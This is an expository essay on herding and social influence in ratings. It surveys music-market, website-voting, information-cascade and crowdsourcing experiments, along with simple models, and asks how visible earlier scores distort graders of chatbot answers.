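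The experiment with false counts fits this explanation fairly well. People downloaded 0.201 songs per play in the world with true counts, compared with 0.169 in the independent group and 0.176 and 0.171 in the two worlds that started with an inverted ranking. High counts alone evidently did not produce the larger increase, which appeared only where the counts led people to better songs. But if false counts led people to worse songs, the rate should have dropped below 0.169, and it didn't. The best songs' later recovery may have made up the difference, or the high counts may have made listeners slightly more willing to download bad songs.

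### Comparing the same song at different counts

A better test compares how people judge the same song when its download count is high and when it is low. But a high count would go with a high download rate even if nobody paid attention to the count, because downloads raise it. In the four worlds where "This Upcoming Winter" did best, for example, 35% of plays led to a download, compared with 24% in the other four. This gap is not clear evidence of herding at the scoring step, because the song did well in those four worlds partly because more of the people who happened to hear it there liked it.

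Hendricks and colleagues dealt with this by testing whether the count at the moment each participant arrived predicted that participant's decisions. They included each song's download rate in the independent group to allow for differences between songs. The analysis covered the more than 40,000 plays in the first two experiments.

Suppose 5% of earlier participants have downloaded a song in one world, but only 1% in another. In experiment 1, a later participant is an estimated 4 percentage points, or slightly less, more likely to play the song in the first world. After playing it, they are an estimated 0.6 points more likely to download it, with a margin of error from 0.5 points less likely to 1.6 points more likely. That is very little compared with an average download rate of 30%. In experiment 2, the same difference makes people about 4 points more likely to play the song and 0.9 points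 less likely to download it afterwards.

This is much better evidence than the graph, and it supports the same conclusion. It also counts against the idea that people downloaded popular songs to like what others liked, because that motive should have raised the download rate among people who had already heard the song.

These results could still mask a small upward effect. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that the negative result in experiment 2 came from a change in the audience. People who pick a song without seeing counts often choose it because something in the title suits their taste. A high count attracts a broader group, many of whom were never likely to enjoy the song. This lowers the download rate of popular songs and could cancel out some herding at the scoring step. To rule that out, researchers would have to assign songs to listeners at random.

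Hendricks and colleagues did not test the star ratings, or experiment 3, where the gap in downloads per play was widest. Both tests are possible with Salganik's public files, which record every rating and download, the order of songs on each participant's screen, and the time of each play. The test of star ratings would compare the stars a song got from people who arrived when its download count was high with the stars it got from people who arrived when the count was low, again allowing for its ratings in the independent group. I expect a small effect at most, because the songs with higher download rates also got more stars (the correlation was 0.87 in experiment 1 and 0.91 in the next two). But the test would be worth doing, because stars are the closest thing in the music market to a grader's score.

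### Changing what people see first

If early leads grow at the selection step, a website should be able to limit them by changing which items people try, even while it displays popularity. Several researchers have explored this with the urn model. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2015) simulated a market that reordered its menu of 50 songs to maximise downloads, using each song's estimated quality as well as its current popularity. This produced more downloads than sorting by popularity, and showing download counts increased the total further. The result depends on the model's assumption that counts never change how people judge a song they have heard.

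The method needs an estimate of quality that doesn't simply repeat the popularity ranking, which seems feasible to get. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) used a statistical model to estimate, from the eight sorted worlds, how many downloads each song would get in the independent group. The estimates were too low by a constant factor but otherwise matched the real numbers closely.

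Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, then tested the idea on people. They divided 1,621 visitors among 16 worlds that all offered the same ten science stories. Visitors chose one story to read and could then recommend it. Some worlds sorted the stories by number of recommendations, and others by recommendations per reader. When both kinds of world showed popularity bars, outcomes were significantly less predictable in those that put the most recommended stories first (p < .01). The researchers could not distinguish the unpredictability of worlds sorted by recommendations per reader from that of worlds without popularity bars, though with four worlds of each kind they could have missed a modest difference.

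Part of the improvement came from the design. The researchers estimated quality from data pooled across all 16 worlds, so every world that sorted by quality had the same order at any given time, while each world that sorted by popularity had its own. Sharing the order would make outcomes more alike even if the quality estimates were poor.

### When people don't choose what to judge

An early lead should matter less when people rely less on counts to decide what to try. Salganik and Watts use this to explain the apparent fall in unpredictability in experiment 3, where people played twice as many songs. Epstein and colleagues use it to explain why social influence had no detectable effect in a ten-song market. These experiments differed in other ways too, but both results are what we would expect if leads grow when people choose which songs to play.

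Assigning items to graders removes the selection step. If a company has three people grade every chatbot answer, each answer gets two more graders whether its first score is high or low. In the urn model, this is like fixing each song's chance of being played, so that downloads no longer bring more listeners. The process that made early leads grow in the music market therefore can't occur, and a visible score can affect the result only by changing the scores that later graders give.

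## How long does an early score keep its pull?

How long an early score affects the result depends on how much independent judgement later people add. If they simply follow the totals, the effect of early luck never wears off. Even a little independent judgement from each person makes it fade, but usually too slowly to help a panel of three or ten graders.

### Counts in an urn

The simplest Pólya urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. The share of red swings widely at first and then settles, because one extra ball makes little difference to an urn that already holds thousands. The final share differs from run to run and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 (Pemantle 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). One run may settle at 23% red and the next at 81%, and the gap will remain however many more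 balls are drawn.

The first draw leaves two balls of one colour and one of the other. From there, the leading colour ends up with the majority three times out of four. Early draws matter less if the urn starts with more balls. With ten of each colour at the start, each colour's final share falls between 39% and 61% in about two-thirds of runs. In the urn model of the music market, the starting balls represented the appeal of the songs' titles.

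This urn assumes that neither colour is better and that each draw depends only on what is already inside. A small inflow of balls that doesn't favour the leader changes the outcome. In an urn that Bernard Friedman studied in 1949, each draw also adds some balls of the other colour. In Pemantle's example, each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other, yet every run ends up half red and half black. Pemantle notes that many people find this counterintuitive.

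But this can take a very long time. In that example, the lead from the first draw shrinks by less than 3% on average over the next million draws. Someone watching the urn could not distinguish it from one that had locked in permanently. For a grading programme, the relevant question is therefore how much of an early score's pull remains after three or ten graders, not whether it would eventually fade.

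### Averages from assigned graders

Now suppose a company assigns each chatbot answer to a fixed number of graders, who see the average of the scores so far. Each grader reports a mixture of that average and their own judgement. The pull, w, is the weight they give to the average, from 0 for a grader who ignores it to 1 for one who copies it:

reported score = (1 − w) × own judgement + w × visible average

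When grader k reports, the k − 1 earlier scores still count towards the new average, and they also influence the new report. The old average therefore has a weight of (k − 1 + w)/k in the new one, which is the same as 1 − (1 − w)/k. Each further grader multiplies the first score's weight by a factor of this kind, so its weight in the average of n scores is

(1 − (1 − w)/2) × (1 − (1 − w)/3) × … × (1 − (1 − w)/n)

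For blind graders, w is 0 and the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which multiply to 1/n. Any pull makes every factor larger. With three graders and a pull of 0.5, the first score's weight is 0.75 × 0.83, or 0.63. The values of w in this table are illustrations, not measurements:

| Pull (w) | First score's weight, 3 graders | 10 graders | 100 graders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (blind) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
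| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

In a large panel of n graders with pull w, the first score's weight shrinks roughly as n to the power −(1 − w). Halving that weight takes twice as many graders if they work blind, four times as many if the pull is 0.5, and 32 times as many if it is 0.8. The weight still goes to zero as long as the pull is below 1, because every grader adds some independent judgement. In this respect the process resembles Friedman's urn rather than Pólya's.

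The first grader's judgement counts for more in the panel's average, and the later graders' judgements count for less. In a panel of three with a pull of 0.5, the first grader's judgement has a weight of 0.63, the second's 0.21 and the third's 0.17. The panel's average is therefore only about as precise as the average of 2.2 blind graders. With the same pull, the average of ten graders is about as precise as that of 5.7 blind graders.

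Yet these panels look more reliable than blind ones, because each grader has moved towards the rest. Suppose blind graders' scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 1. The three graders' reported scores will spread only about half as much. With that smaller spread, the usual formula for the error of an average gives about 0.29, but the real error is typically 0.68. High agreement among graders who can see each other's scores is therefore poor evidence that their average is right.

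For simplicity, the model uses the same pull for every grader, whether the visible average comes from one earlier score or fifty, and whether it is close to the grader's own opinion or far from it. It also ignores rounding and assumes that the graders' own judgements are independent. If graders see only the score just before theirs instead of the running average, the first score affects later graders only through the scores in between, so its influence fades faster. With ten graders and a pull of 0.5, its weight in the final average is then 0.20 instead of 0.35.

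### What happens over 500 answers

A company evaluating a model will look at its average score over many answers. Suppose three graders score each of 500 answers, again with a standard deviation of 1 between blind graders. The typical chance error in the model's overall average due to grader noise (its standard error) is 0.026 if they work blind. With a pull of 0.5 and a random choice of first grader for each answer, it rises only to 0.030. The company could offset this increase by grading about 690 answers instead of 500.

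The result is much worse if the same person always goes first. Suppose this grader scores half a point too high and the others don't. In a blind panel, that grader has a third of the weight and raises the model's average by 0.17. With a pull of 0.5, the same grader raises it by 0.31, about ten times the standard error. Grading more answers doesn't reduce this error, because it is the same for every answer.

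A shared first scorer is therefore a far greater danger than herding among graders in random order. In theory, randomizing the order is an easy remedy. If the lenient grader stays on every panel but is equally likely to go first, second or third, the shift falls back to 0.17, because the weights of the three positions average one third.

If the company only wants to compare two models, the shift may not matter. A grader who scores both models' answers first, and is equally lenient to both, raises both averages by 0.31 and leaves the difference unchanged. But if that grader goes first for one model and an unbiased grader goes first for the other, two equally good models will appear to differ by 0.31. An AI judge that gives higher scores to one model's style causes a similar problem even if it goes first for both, since its errors don't cancel.

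### Unbiased, but slow to converge

The contrast between random and shared first graders reflects a distinction that Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2022), in *The Bandwagon Effect*, apply to website ratings. Earlier researchers had mostly described the effect of visible ratings as a statistical bias, an error that would remain after averaging over many repetitions. Knyazev and Oosterhuis prove that there is no such bias in a simple model, but the average rating in any single run may approach the true value very slowly, or never.

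In this model, users rate an item 1 if they like it and 0 if they don't. As in the model of assigned graders, the chance of a 1 is a weighted average of the true share of people who like the item and the average rating so far. Suppose 40% of people truly like an item and the pull is 0.5. The expected average after ten ratings is 0.61 if the first rating is a 1, and 0.26 if it is a 0. The first case happens 40% of the time and the second 60%, so the average over many repetitions is exactly 0.40, but that doesn't help someone who has only one set of ten ratings.

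Knyazev and Oosterhuis simulated this process 1,000 times for each of three strengths of pull, letting the pull grow as ratings accumulated. They counted how many ratings it took before 90% of the runs were close to the true value of 0.40:

| Pull | Ratings needed to be within 0.05 | Within 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Fewer than 300 | About 8,000 |
| Rising towards 0.4 | More than 1,000 | More than 33,000 |
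| Rising towards 0.9 | More than 1,000,000 | Not reached |

These numbers would overstate the problem for graders who score on a fine scale. A yes-or-no vote can't be partial, so each voter adds a full vote's worth of random variation to the tally that later voters see. With a constant pull of 0.4, a large group of voters who see the tally needs about five times as many votes as a blind group to be equally precise. Graders whose numerical scores are averaged need only about 1.8 times as many scores, because a grader who moves towards the average also reports less of their own error.

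Convergence can fail if the pull approaches 1 fast enough as ratings accumulate. Knyazev and Oosterhuis prove that the average cannot settle reliably on the true value if the squares of the weights people give their own judgement add up to a finite number. One of their examples is a weight of 1/n for the nth person.

That example is more realistic than it looks. A grader who sees the average of 50 earlier scores, and assumes each is an independent opinion as good as their own, should give their own judgement a weight of 1/51. If every grader does this, the first score's weight in the average of n scores is (n + 1)/(2n), which is 0.67 for three graders, 0.55 for ten, and never less than half. The graders are trying to give their best estimate, but they count the first opinion again each time it reappears in someone else's score.

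An analyst who knows the size of the pull can correct for it afterwards by working backwards from each report to the grader's own judgement. Knyazev and Oosterhuis tried several such corrections. Under a strong pull, the best one converged much sooner than the plain average but did not recover all the lost precision. When they had to estimate the pull from 20 simulated groups of 100 ratings each, they put its eventual value at 0.67 instead of the true 0.9, and the corrections then helped only moderately.

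The finding of no bias assumes that the first raters are typical of all raters. Knyazev and Oosterhuis acknowledge that an item's fans may rate it early, in which case the early error has a consistent direction. A lenient grader who always goes first breaks the same assumption.

### Pass or fail

Many graders give a label such as pass or fail instead of a score. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how soon an information cascade can start among people who see only each other's yes-or-no choices. In a cascade, everyone sensibly ignores their own evidence. In an example close to grading, a journal referee who learns that two other journals have rejected a paper may reject it too, whatever the referee thinks of it.

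Suppose again that good and bad answers are equally common and that each grader's private opinion is right 70% of the time. The graders see all earlier labels in order:

1. The first grader follows their own opinion.
2. The second grader does the same if the two opinions agree. If they disagree, the evidence is evenly balanced, so the second grader tosses a coin.
3. If the first two labels differ, they cancel out and the third grader is in the same position as the first. If both are passes, the odds that the answer is good are about 3 to 1. Two fully independent passes would give odds of more than 5 to 1, but the second pass may have come from a coin toss. A private opinion that the answer is bad has odds of only 7 to 3. The third grader should pass the answer either way.

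Everyone can work out that the third grader would have passed the answer regardless, so the fourth grader learns nothing from the third label. The fourth grader and everyone after them face the same choice with the same evidence, so fifty passes in a row contain no more information than the first two.

After two graders, there is a 59.5% chance of a correct cascade, a 19.5% chance of a wrong one and a 21% chance of neither. If there is neither, the process starts again, so the long-run chance of a wrong cascade is 0.195/0.79, or about 25%. After four graders, only about 4% of answers have no cascade.

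A panel of any size that labels answers in this way is therefore right about 75% of the time. That is better than one grader but worse than a majority vote of three blind graders, which is right 78% of the time. With a hundred blind graders, the majority would almost never be wrong.

Small changes to the rules have large effects. If graders follow their own opinion in a tie instead of tossing a coin, the second label always reveals the second grader's opinion. Under this rule, a formula in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues) gives a wrong-cascade share of about 16%.

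Having a better grader go first can make the result worse. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that if people know the first person is even slightly more accurate than they are, everyone after that person should defer to the first judgment. In the grading example, putting a grader who is right 71% of the time first would reduce the panel's accuracy from 75% to 71%. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, avoided this problem by voting in reverse order of seniority.

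The model assumes that graders want only to be right, know how accurate they and the others are, and reason correctly about what each label reveals. It also depends on coarse labels. If graders could report exactly how confident they are, each report would reveal something about the grader's own opinion, and a cascade would not normally form.

But adding a few options doesn't always help. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who are right 70% of the time and lose points according to the square of their error. With only pass (1) and fail (0) to choose from, the first person follows their own opinion. If there is also a middle option (0.5), the first person should choose it whatever their opinion, because the penalty for being wrong at either extreme is so large. Everyone else then does the same, and nobody learns anything. With five options, the typical long-run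 error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2.

### What people did in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt tested the theory in 1997 with groups of six. Participants guessed in turn which of two alternatives was correct, after seeing the earlier guesses and a private signal that was right two-thirds of the time. Anderson and Holt reported strong support for the theory. But according to Goeree and colleagues, people went against a cascade more than a quarter of the time when their signal contradicted it, compared with about 5% of the time when their signal agreed with it.

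Six people are too few to show whether cascades last, so Goeree and colleagues ran 322 sequences of 20 or 40 people. They counted a cascade as started once one alternative was two guesses ahead, and this happened in every sequence. Only 25 of the cascades lasted to the end, though in theory all of them should have. In the sequences of 40 people, 8 out of 116 lasted.

In 84% of cases, the person who broke a cascade had a private signal that contradicted it. A break therefore gave later participants new evidence, and when a sequence switched alternatives, it usually switched from the wrong one to the right one.

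Some apparent cascades may not involve copying. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better than correct statistical reasoning did. People who follow that rule will often make the same choice, because their signals are usually right. A run of identical labels therefore doesn't prove that graders influenced each other.

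Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 such experiments. The average participant went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were higher than 2 to 1, although any odds above even would have justified switching. The exact threshold depends on how one estimates those odds, but this stubbornness would often prevent a cascade. In the grading example, when a third grader dislikes an answer that two others have passed, the odds that the third grader's own judgment is wrong are only 1.3 to 1. But stubbornness also makes labels more informative. If the second grader passes only answers they like, the odds rise to 2.3 to 1, enough to persuade the average participant.

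These experiments support a model in which people partly follow others and partly follow their own judgement. They don't show how strong the pull is in AI grading, because the participants knew how reliable their signals were, while someone grading a chatbot's medical advice as pass or fail often doesn't know how reliable their own judgement is. Self-correction also needs many people. Goeree and colleagues observed it in sequences of 20 and 40, but in a panel of three, only one grader is left to break a run that the first two started.

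## Do visible votes change the votes of website users?

Many websites let readers vote on each other's comments and show the running total beside each one. Researchers can test these sites for herding by casting false votes on randomly chosen comments and watching how real users vote afterwards. These voters are more like graders than the laboratory participants were, because nobody tells them how reliable their own judgement is.

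### One false vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave 101,281 comments a false up vote, a false down vote or no vote. The three groups of comments were equally good on average, so later differences between them came from the false votes.

A false up vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up. This increase is relative, so if 5 in 100 viewers would have voted the comment up anyway, between 6 and 7 would do so after a false up vote. But the effect accumulated, and these comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average. According to MIT News, they were also 30% more likely to get a very high rating.

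In the music market, early leads grew mostly when listeners chose which songs to play. That explanation works less well for website comments. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, point out that the site sorted comments by recency, so a false vote could not move a comment up the page.

The ratings could still have risen without anyone changing their opinion, if a high rating encouraged generous people to vote and harsh ones to stay silent. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a post on his website, recalls that this possibility was a sticking point for the journal's reviewers. The researchers had observed the same users voting on many comments, and they found little sign that false votes attracted different kinds of voters. But the same groups of users cast a different proportion of up votes when they saw a false vote. Taylor concludes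 that changed opinion was at least one significant part of the effect. Changed opinion is also the part that matters most for graders, because they have to score whatever they are assigned.

### Why the false down votes had little effect

False down votes barely changed the final ratings. Some users added their own down votes, but others responded with up votes, and the two reactions cancelled out. Aral told MIT News that people are more sceptical of negative influence.

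The asymmetry could also arise if people followed high and low votes equally. False votes of both kinds made people more likely to vote, and most votes on the site were up votes. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Votes per 100 viewers | Share of up votes | Up votes minus down votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No false vote | 10 | 80% | 6 |
| False up vote | 12 | 85% | 8.4 |
| False down vote | 12 | 75% | 6 |

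Here the false votes shift opinion by five percentage points in either direction, but only the up vote changes the result, because the extra voters after a false down vote offset the harsher opinions. Muchnik and colleagues attribute their results to a similar mixture of changed opinion, higher turnout and a general tendency to vote up.

This makes it risky to assume that a low first score is harmless in a grading programme. If every answer gets three graders, a low score can't attract extra graders to offset it. If graders resist low scores more than high ones, a random grading order won't cancel the errors, because the upward shifts will be larger than the downward ones.

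Negative opinions can have more influence than positive ones. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) varied the comments below a racial justice organisation's Facebook posts, which reached about a million people. Opposing comments raised the number of reactions, comments and link clicks by 15% to 43%, while supportive comments had little effect. These numbers measure attention rather than approval, but in a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments also made people's attitudes less progressive and reduced their donations.

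The effect of false up votes on the news site appeared in politics, culture and society, and business, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news. The economist Matthew Jackson asked whether a topic's subjectivity or emotional content might explain this. Subjectivity alone doesn't explain it well, since "fun" is surely at least as subjective as business. Some of the differences may also be chance, because each topic had only a fraction of the comments. The effect also depended on whether people were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies, a distinction that rarely applies to someone grading a chatbot.

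### When votes also decide what people see

Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit, whose votes some developers have used as training data for AI models. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program randomly gave each of 93,019 new posts an up vote, a down vote or no vote. Four days later, it recorded each post's score, and they subtracted their own vote.

Posts with a false up vote ended with scores 11% higher on average, and posts with a false down vote ended 5% lower. Most posts ended with a score of 2 or less whatever the program did, and the differences were mainly among the higher-scoring ones. A false up vote made a post about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000.

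Reddit posts move up the page when they get votes, unlike the comments on the other site. More people then see them, and since most Reddit votes are upvotes, more viewers usually means a higher score. Glenski and Weninger think this extra visibility explains most of the increase. The result therefore resembles experiment 2 of the music market, where popular songs also got the best positions, and it provides little evidence about whether people judged the posts differently.

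They also tested comments, with different results. A false up vote did not significantly raise the average score, although tests on the whole distribution of scores did detect a difference. A false down vote lowered the average by 37%. Reddit by default showed only the top 200 comments on a post, so in a busy discussion one down vote could be enough to hide a comment from users who might have voted it back up.

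The comment results need more caution than the post results. Each comment had an equal chance of getting an up vote, a down vote or nothing, so each group should have contained about 32,000 comments, but the groups contained 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952. Chance can't plausibly explain gaps that large, so the groups may have differed in other ways too.

Glenski and Weninger examined 500 Reddit communities and found a significant effect of up votes on posts in 22% of them, of down votes in 21.6%, and of both in 5.4%. If the two effects were unrelated, about 4.8% of communities would be expected to show both. The overlap should have been larger if some communities were generally more inclined to herd, which is a reason to be wary of explanations for why one community or topic herds and another does not.

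A more recent experiment found that adding up votes to questions brought them more attention but not more votes from other users. In *Good Question!* (2026), Wachs, Röseler and colleagues randomly added zero, one or two up votes to new questions on the programming site Stack Overflow in 2022. Of the 22,856 questions they analysed, those with an added vote got about 12 more views in four weeks than the usual 75, and were 9 percentage points more likely to get a new answer.

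However, people rarely vote on such questions. Questions without an added vote gained an average of only 0.07 votes in four weeks. Wachs and colleagues could not rule out a relative increase of nearly a quarter, almost as large as the effect on the news site. Their result is still a warning that an early vote can bring an item more attention without making people score it higher.

The effects of position and herding are hard to separate using ordinary voting records. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) reports that earlier statistical models of helpfulness votes could not correct for both at once.

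### Seeing the crowd's answer first

Votes on comments have no correct answer, so these experiments can't show whether visible votes make people less accurate. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 online workers to 1,000 questions that had correct answers. The questions covered 50 subjects, such as dog breeds, product prices and the emotions on people's faces.

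Some workers saw no earlier answers. Others saw the crowd's answer so far, the three most recent answers, or three answers from the most confident people. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular choices for multiple-choice questions. The first three people to answer each question saw no one else's answer.

On multiple-choice questions, the most popular answer was right 72% of the time when people answered alone and 67% of the time when they saw the crowd's answer first. That is about 30 more wrong answers on 600 questions. Showing the three most recent answers, or the three given with the most confidence, made no significant difference.

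The results for numerical questions were more mixed. When people saw the crowd's answer first, the final median beat 63% of the individuals who had answered alone, compared with 66% without any social information. But the median's average relative error fell from 0.22 to 0.19. A few large errors can dominate an average, so visible answers may have prevented some of these while making the typical result slightly worse.

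Simoiu and colleagues traced the damage to poor early answers. When the first three answers happened to be poor, the crowd recovered if later people saw only recent or confident answers, but not if they saw the crowd's answer. The error persisted even though more than a hundred people typically answered each question in each group and the display showed how many answers the crowd's answer was based on. This fits the model of assigned graders, in which the influence of an early score fades faster when people see recent scores instead of a running average.

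### Do early advantages last?

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt has produced evidence on both sides of this question. In 2014, he and his colleagues gave early boosts to randomly chosen people and projects on four websites (Healy 2014, *Success Breeds Success Up to a Point*). On Kickstarter, where people raise money for projects, 70% of projects that received a small donation from the researchers attracted further donors, compared with 39% of the rest.

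Their test on the review site Epinions is closer to grading. The researchers chose 305 new reviews that they considered very helpful and gave some of them a "very helpful" rating. Two weeks later, those reviews had an average of 14.9 positive ratings from other people, compared with 11.4 for the rest. These figures count positive ratings and don't measure the average score, so more people may have rated the reviews without rating them more generously.

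Giving projects four early donations instead of one added little. In a second Kickstarter test, 32% of projects attracted donors with no early donation, 74% did after one and 87% did after four. The difference between one and four was not statistically significant. The early donations also had no detectable effect on how many projects reached their funding goal.

In the original study of 200 petitions on the petition site Change.org, adding a dozen signatures had no significant effect. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated the test in *Success Breeds Success in Collective Political Behavior* (2016) with 400 petitions that were more uniform. Adding more signatures led to more new ones, but the effect was small.

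Van de Rijt later argued in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that people usually overturn an undeserved lead if enough of them take part. He reasoned that a worse option can keep its lead only if each new person's chance of choosing it is at least as high as its current share of the votes. Suppose 15% of people would choose an option on its merits, but it starts with 95% of the votes. If people move halfway towards the tally, 55% of them choose it, so its share keeps falling as more people choose.

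To test this, he recruited 5,068 online workers and asked them seven questions with two options each, such as which of two pieces of music they preferred. Most saw a false tally in which the less popular option had about 93% of the votes. The first hundred people chose that option about half the time. By the end, most people had chosen the better option on all seven questions. ("Better" here means the option that most people chose when they saw no tally.)

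The correction took a long time because the false tally gave the worse option a lead of roughly a hundred votes. If 60% of people choose the better option, each new person reduces the lead by only 0.2 votes on average, so it takes about 500 people to eliminate it. This helps explain why Simoiu and colleagues, who had just over a hundred people per question, saw no recovery from bad starts. Another likely reason is that many of their questions were about facts people didn't know, which makes it harder to resist a wrong answer.

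In a version where people saw only the options that two randomly chosen earlier participants had picked, the worse option did keep its lead on two of the seven questions. If both earlier participants had picked the same option, the program recorded that choice automatically. Unpopular options therefore had fewer chances to recover, like low-ranked songs or hidden Reddit comments.

Van de Rijt also reanalysed the music market. In 15 of the 16 worlds in the first two experiments, downloads matched the independent group's preferences more closely in the second half than in the first. In experiment 1, second-half downloads matched them almost as closely as independent downloads would have. This comparison measures the order of the songs, not the size of their leads. He accepts that social influence can exaggerate the difference between a good option and a slightly worse one for much longer.

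*Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in online communities where people vote publicly, one at a time, to make decisions. Later voters tended to defer to the earlier discussion, so the winning margins overstated independent support, though the choices themselves still seemed sound. That would be reassuring if graders only had to pick the better of two answers, but less so if a company wanted to know whether an answer deserved a 3 or a 4.

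### From voters to graders

The news-site experiment shows that a single visible vote can change the next person's vote, even when it doesn't change what people see first. But the 25% rise on that site is unlikely to be a good estimate of what a visible high score would do to a grading panel. Website users choose what to vote on and usually don't vote at all, so an early vote can change a rating just by encouraging more of them to vote, which can't happen when graders must score every item.

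Graders also usually have a rubric, a written set of criteria for each score, which might reduce the influence of a colleague's opinion. A wine tasting by Willer and colleagues, which van de Rijt reanalysed, suggests that this depends on how obvious the differences in quality are. Tasters graded three wines from A to F after seeing false grades from four earlier tasters. Two of the wines were identical, but about two-thirds of the tasters preferred the one with the higher false grades, counting ties as half. The third wine contained vinegar, and only 17% ranked it above the lower-graded of the two identical wines, even though its false grades were higher than that wine's. A rubric might make a factual error similarly hard to overlook, but it would help less in choosing between two competent answers that differ mainly in style.

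Finally, graders are paid, unlike website voters, but payment alone doesn't seem to prevent herding. Simoiu and colleagues paid their workers for each set of questions, with a bonus for doing better than others, and showing them the crowd's answer still made the crowd less accurate on multiple-choice questions. But those workers were answering timed quiz questions without a rubric, which is quite different from grading a chatbot's answer against written criteria.

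## Do paid annotators follow labels they are shown?

In the experiment closest to a grading programme, paid workers with written guidelines still followed the votes they were shown. Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge search results. After reading guidelines on what counts as relevant, each worker saw a document and a short description of a topic, and labelled the document relevant or not relevant. The study treated labels by expert assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as correct. Workers who saw no other votes matched the experts about 80% of the time.

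### Votes from other workers

In the first test, Eickhoff showed workers invented votes from ten earlier workers. The test used 300 pairs of topics and documents, and in half of them the document was relevant to the topic. Eickhoff varied how many of the ten votes were "relevant". The higher this number, the more often real workers chose "relevant", whether or not the document was. Numbers from 4 to 6 had little effect. Low numbers pushed labels down somewhat less than high numbers pushed them up. Extra voters could explain a similar difference on the news site, but not this one, because Eickhoff's workers had to label whatever they were given.

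The second test showed workers the true votes so far, and accuracy fell from 80% to 76%. As votes accumulated, workers' agreement with the majority rose steeply when they could see the votes, but only gently when the votes were hidden. Eickhoff concluded that some early votes were wrong and later workers followed them.

However, copying alone can't explain the fall in individual accuracy. A worker who copies an earlier vote is right as often as the person who cast it, so accuracy would have stayed at 80%. Workers must have followed wrong votes more readily than right ones, or done the task worse for some other reason. Perhaps they read less carefully because they expected to have votes to rely on.

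Eickhoff then ran a larger comparison with 500 pairs from each of nine yearly rounds of NIST's search competitions, and three workers per pair. (The paper gives the total as 135,000 labels across five versions of the task, but 500 pairs, nine rounds, three workers and five versions multiply to 67,500.) Overall accuracy was 0.79 without visible votes and 0.69 with them. The last two columns of this table concern the ranking of search systems, which is explained below.

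| Documents | Year | Accuracy, votes hidden | Accuracy, votes visible | Match with expert ranking, votes hidden | Match with expert ranking, votes visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 2013 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Web pages | 2014 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Medical papers | 2014 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Medical papers | 2015 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
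| Medical papers | 2016 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| News | 1992 | 0.82 | 0.65 | – | – |
| News | 1993 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| News | 1994 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| News | 1995 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

The loss of accuracy was statistically significant in six of the nine rounds, but its size varied widely. For news articles, visible votes lowered accuracy by 3 points in the 1994 round and 22 points in the 1995 round. Bad luck with the first votes is unlikely to explain this difference, because it should mostly average out over 500 pairs. The effect must depend on something about the topics or the workers that the experiment did not identify, so I would not use the overall 10-point drop to predict the effect in another programme.

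Another part of the study shows that a worker's own hasty first answer can reduce accuracy at least as much as seeing other people's votes. Workers first judged each document from its age, its length and a random number, and could change their answer after reading the text. Their final answers were 67% accurate, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once. In the larger comparison, this procedure reduced accuracy to 63%, which was lower than with visible votes.

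### What the labels did to rankings and trained systems

Organisations collect relevance labels to find out which search system is best. Eickhoff ranked between 30 and 178 systems that had entered each competition, once using the workers' labels and once using the experts', and compared the two rankings. On the scale used in the table, 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Visible votes made the match worse in seven of the eight rounds for which old entries were available, by an average of 0.11. The errors did not cancel out, even though many documents contributed to each system's score.

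Developers also train systems on such labels, as they do on some human judgements of chatbot answers. Eickhoff trained two kinds of ranking system and tested them against the experts' labels, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. A neural network scored 0.20 on web pages, 0.15 on medical papers and 0.23 on news when trained on labels from workers who saw votes, and 0.30, 0.21 and 0.28 when trained on labels from workers who saw none. In all three cases, visible votes made the network worse than a standard word-matching formula that needs no training. The other system, based on decision trees, scored 0.01 to 0.04 lower with visible votes but was still better than the formula.

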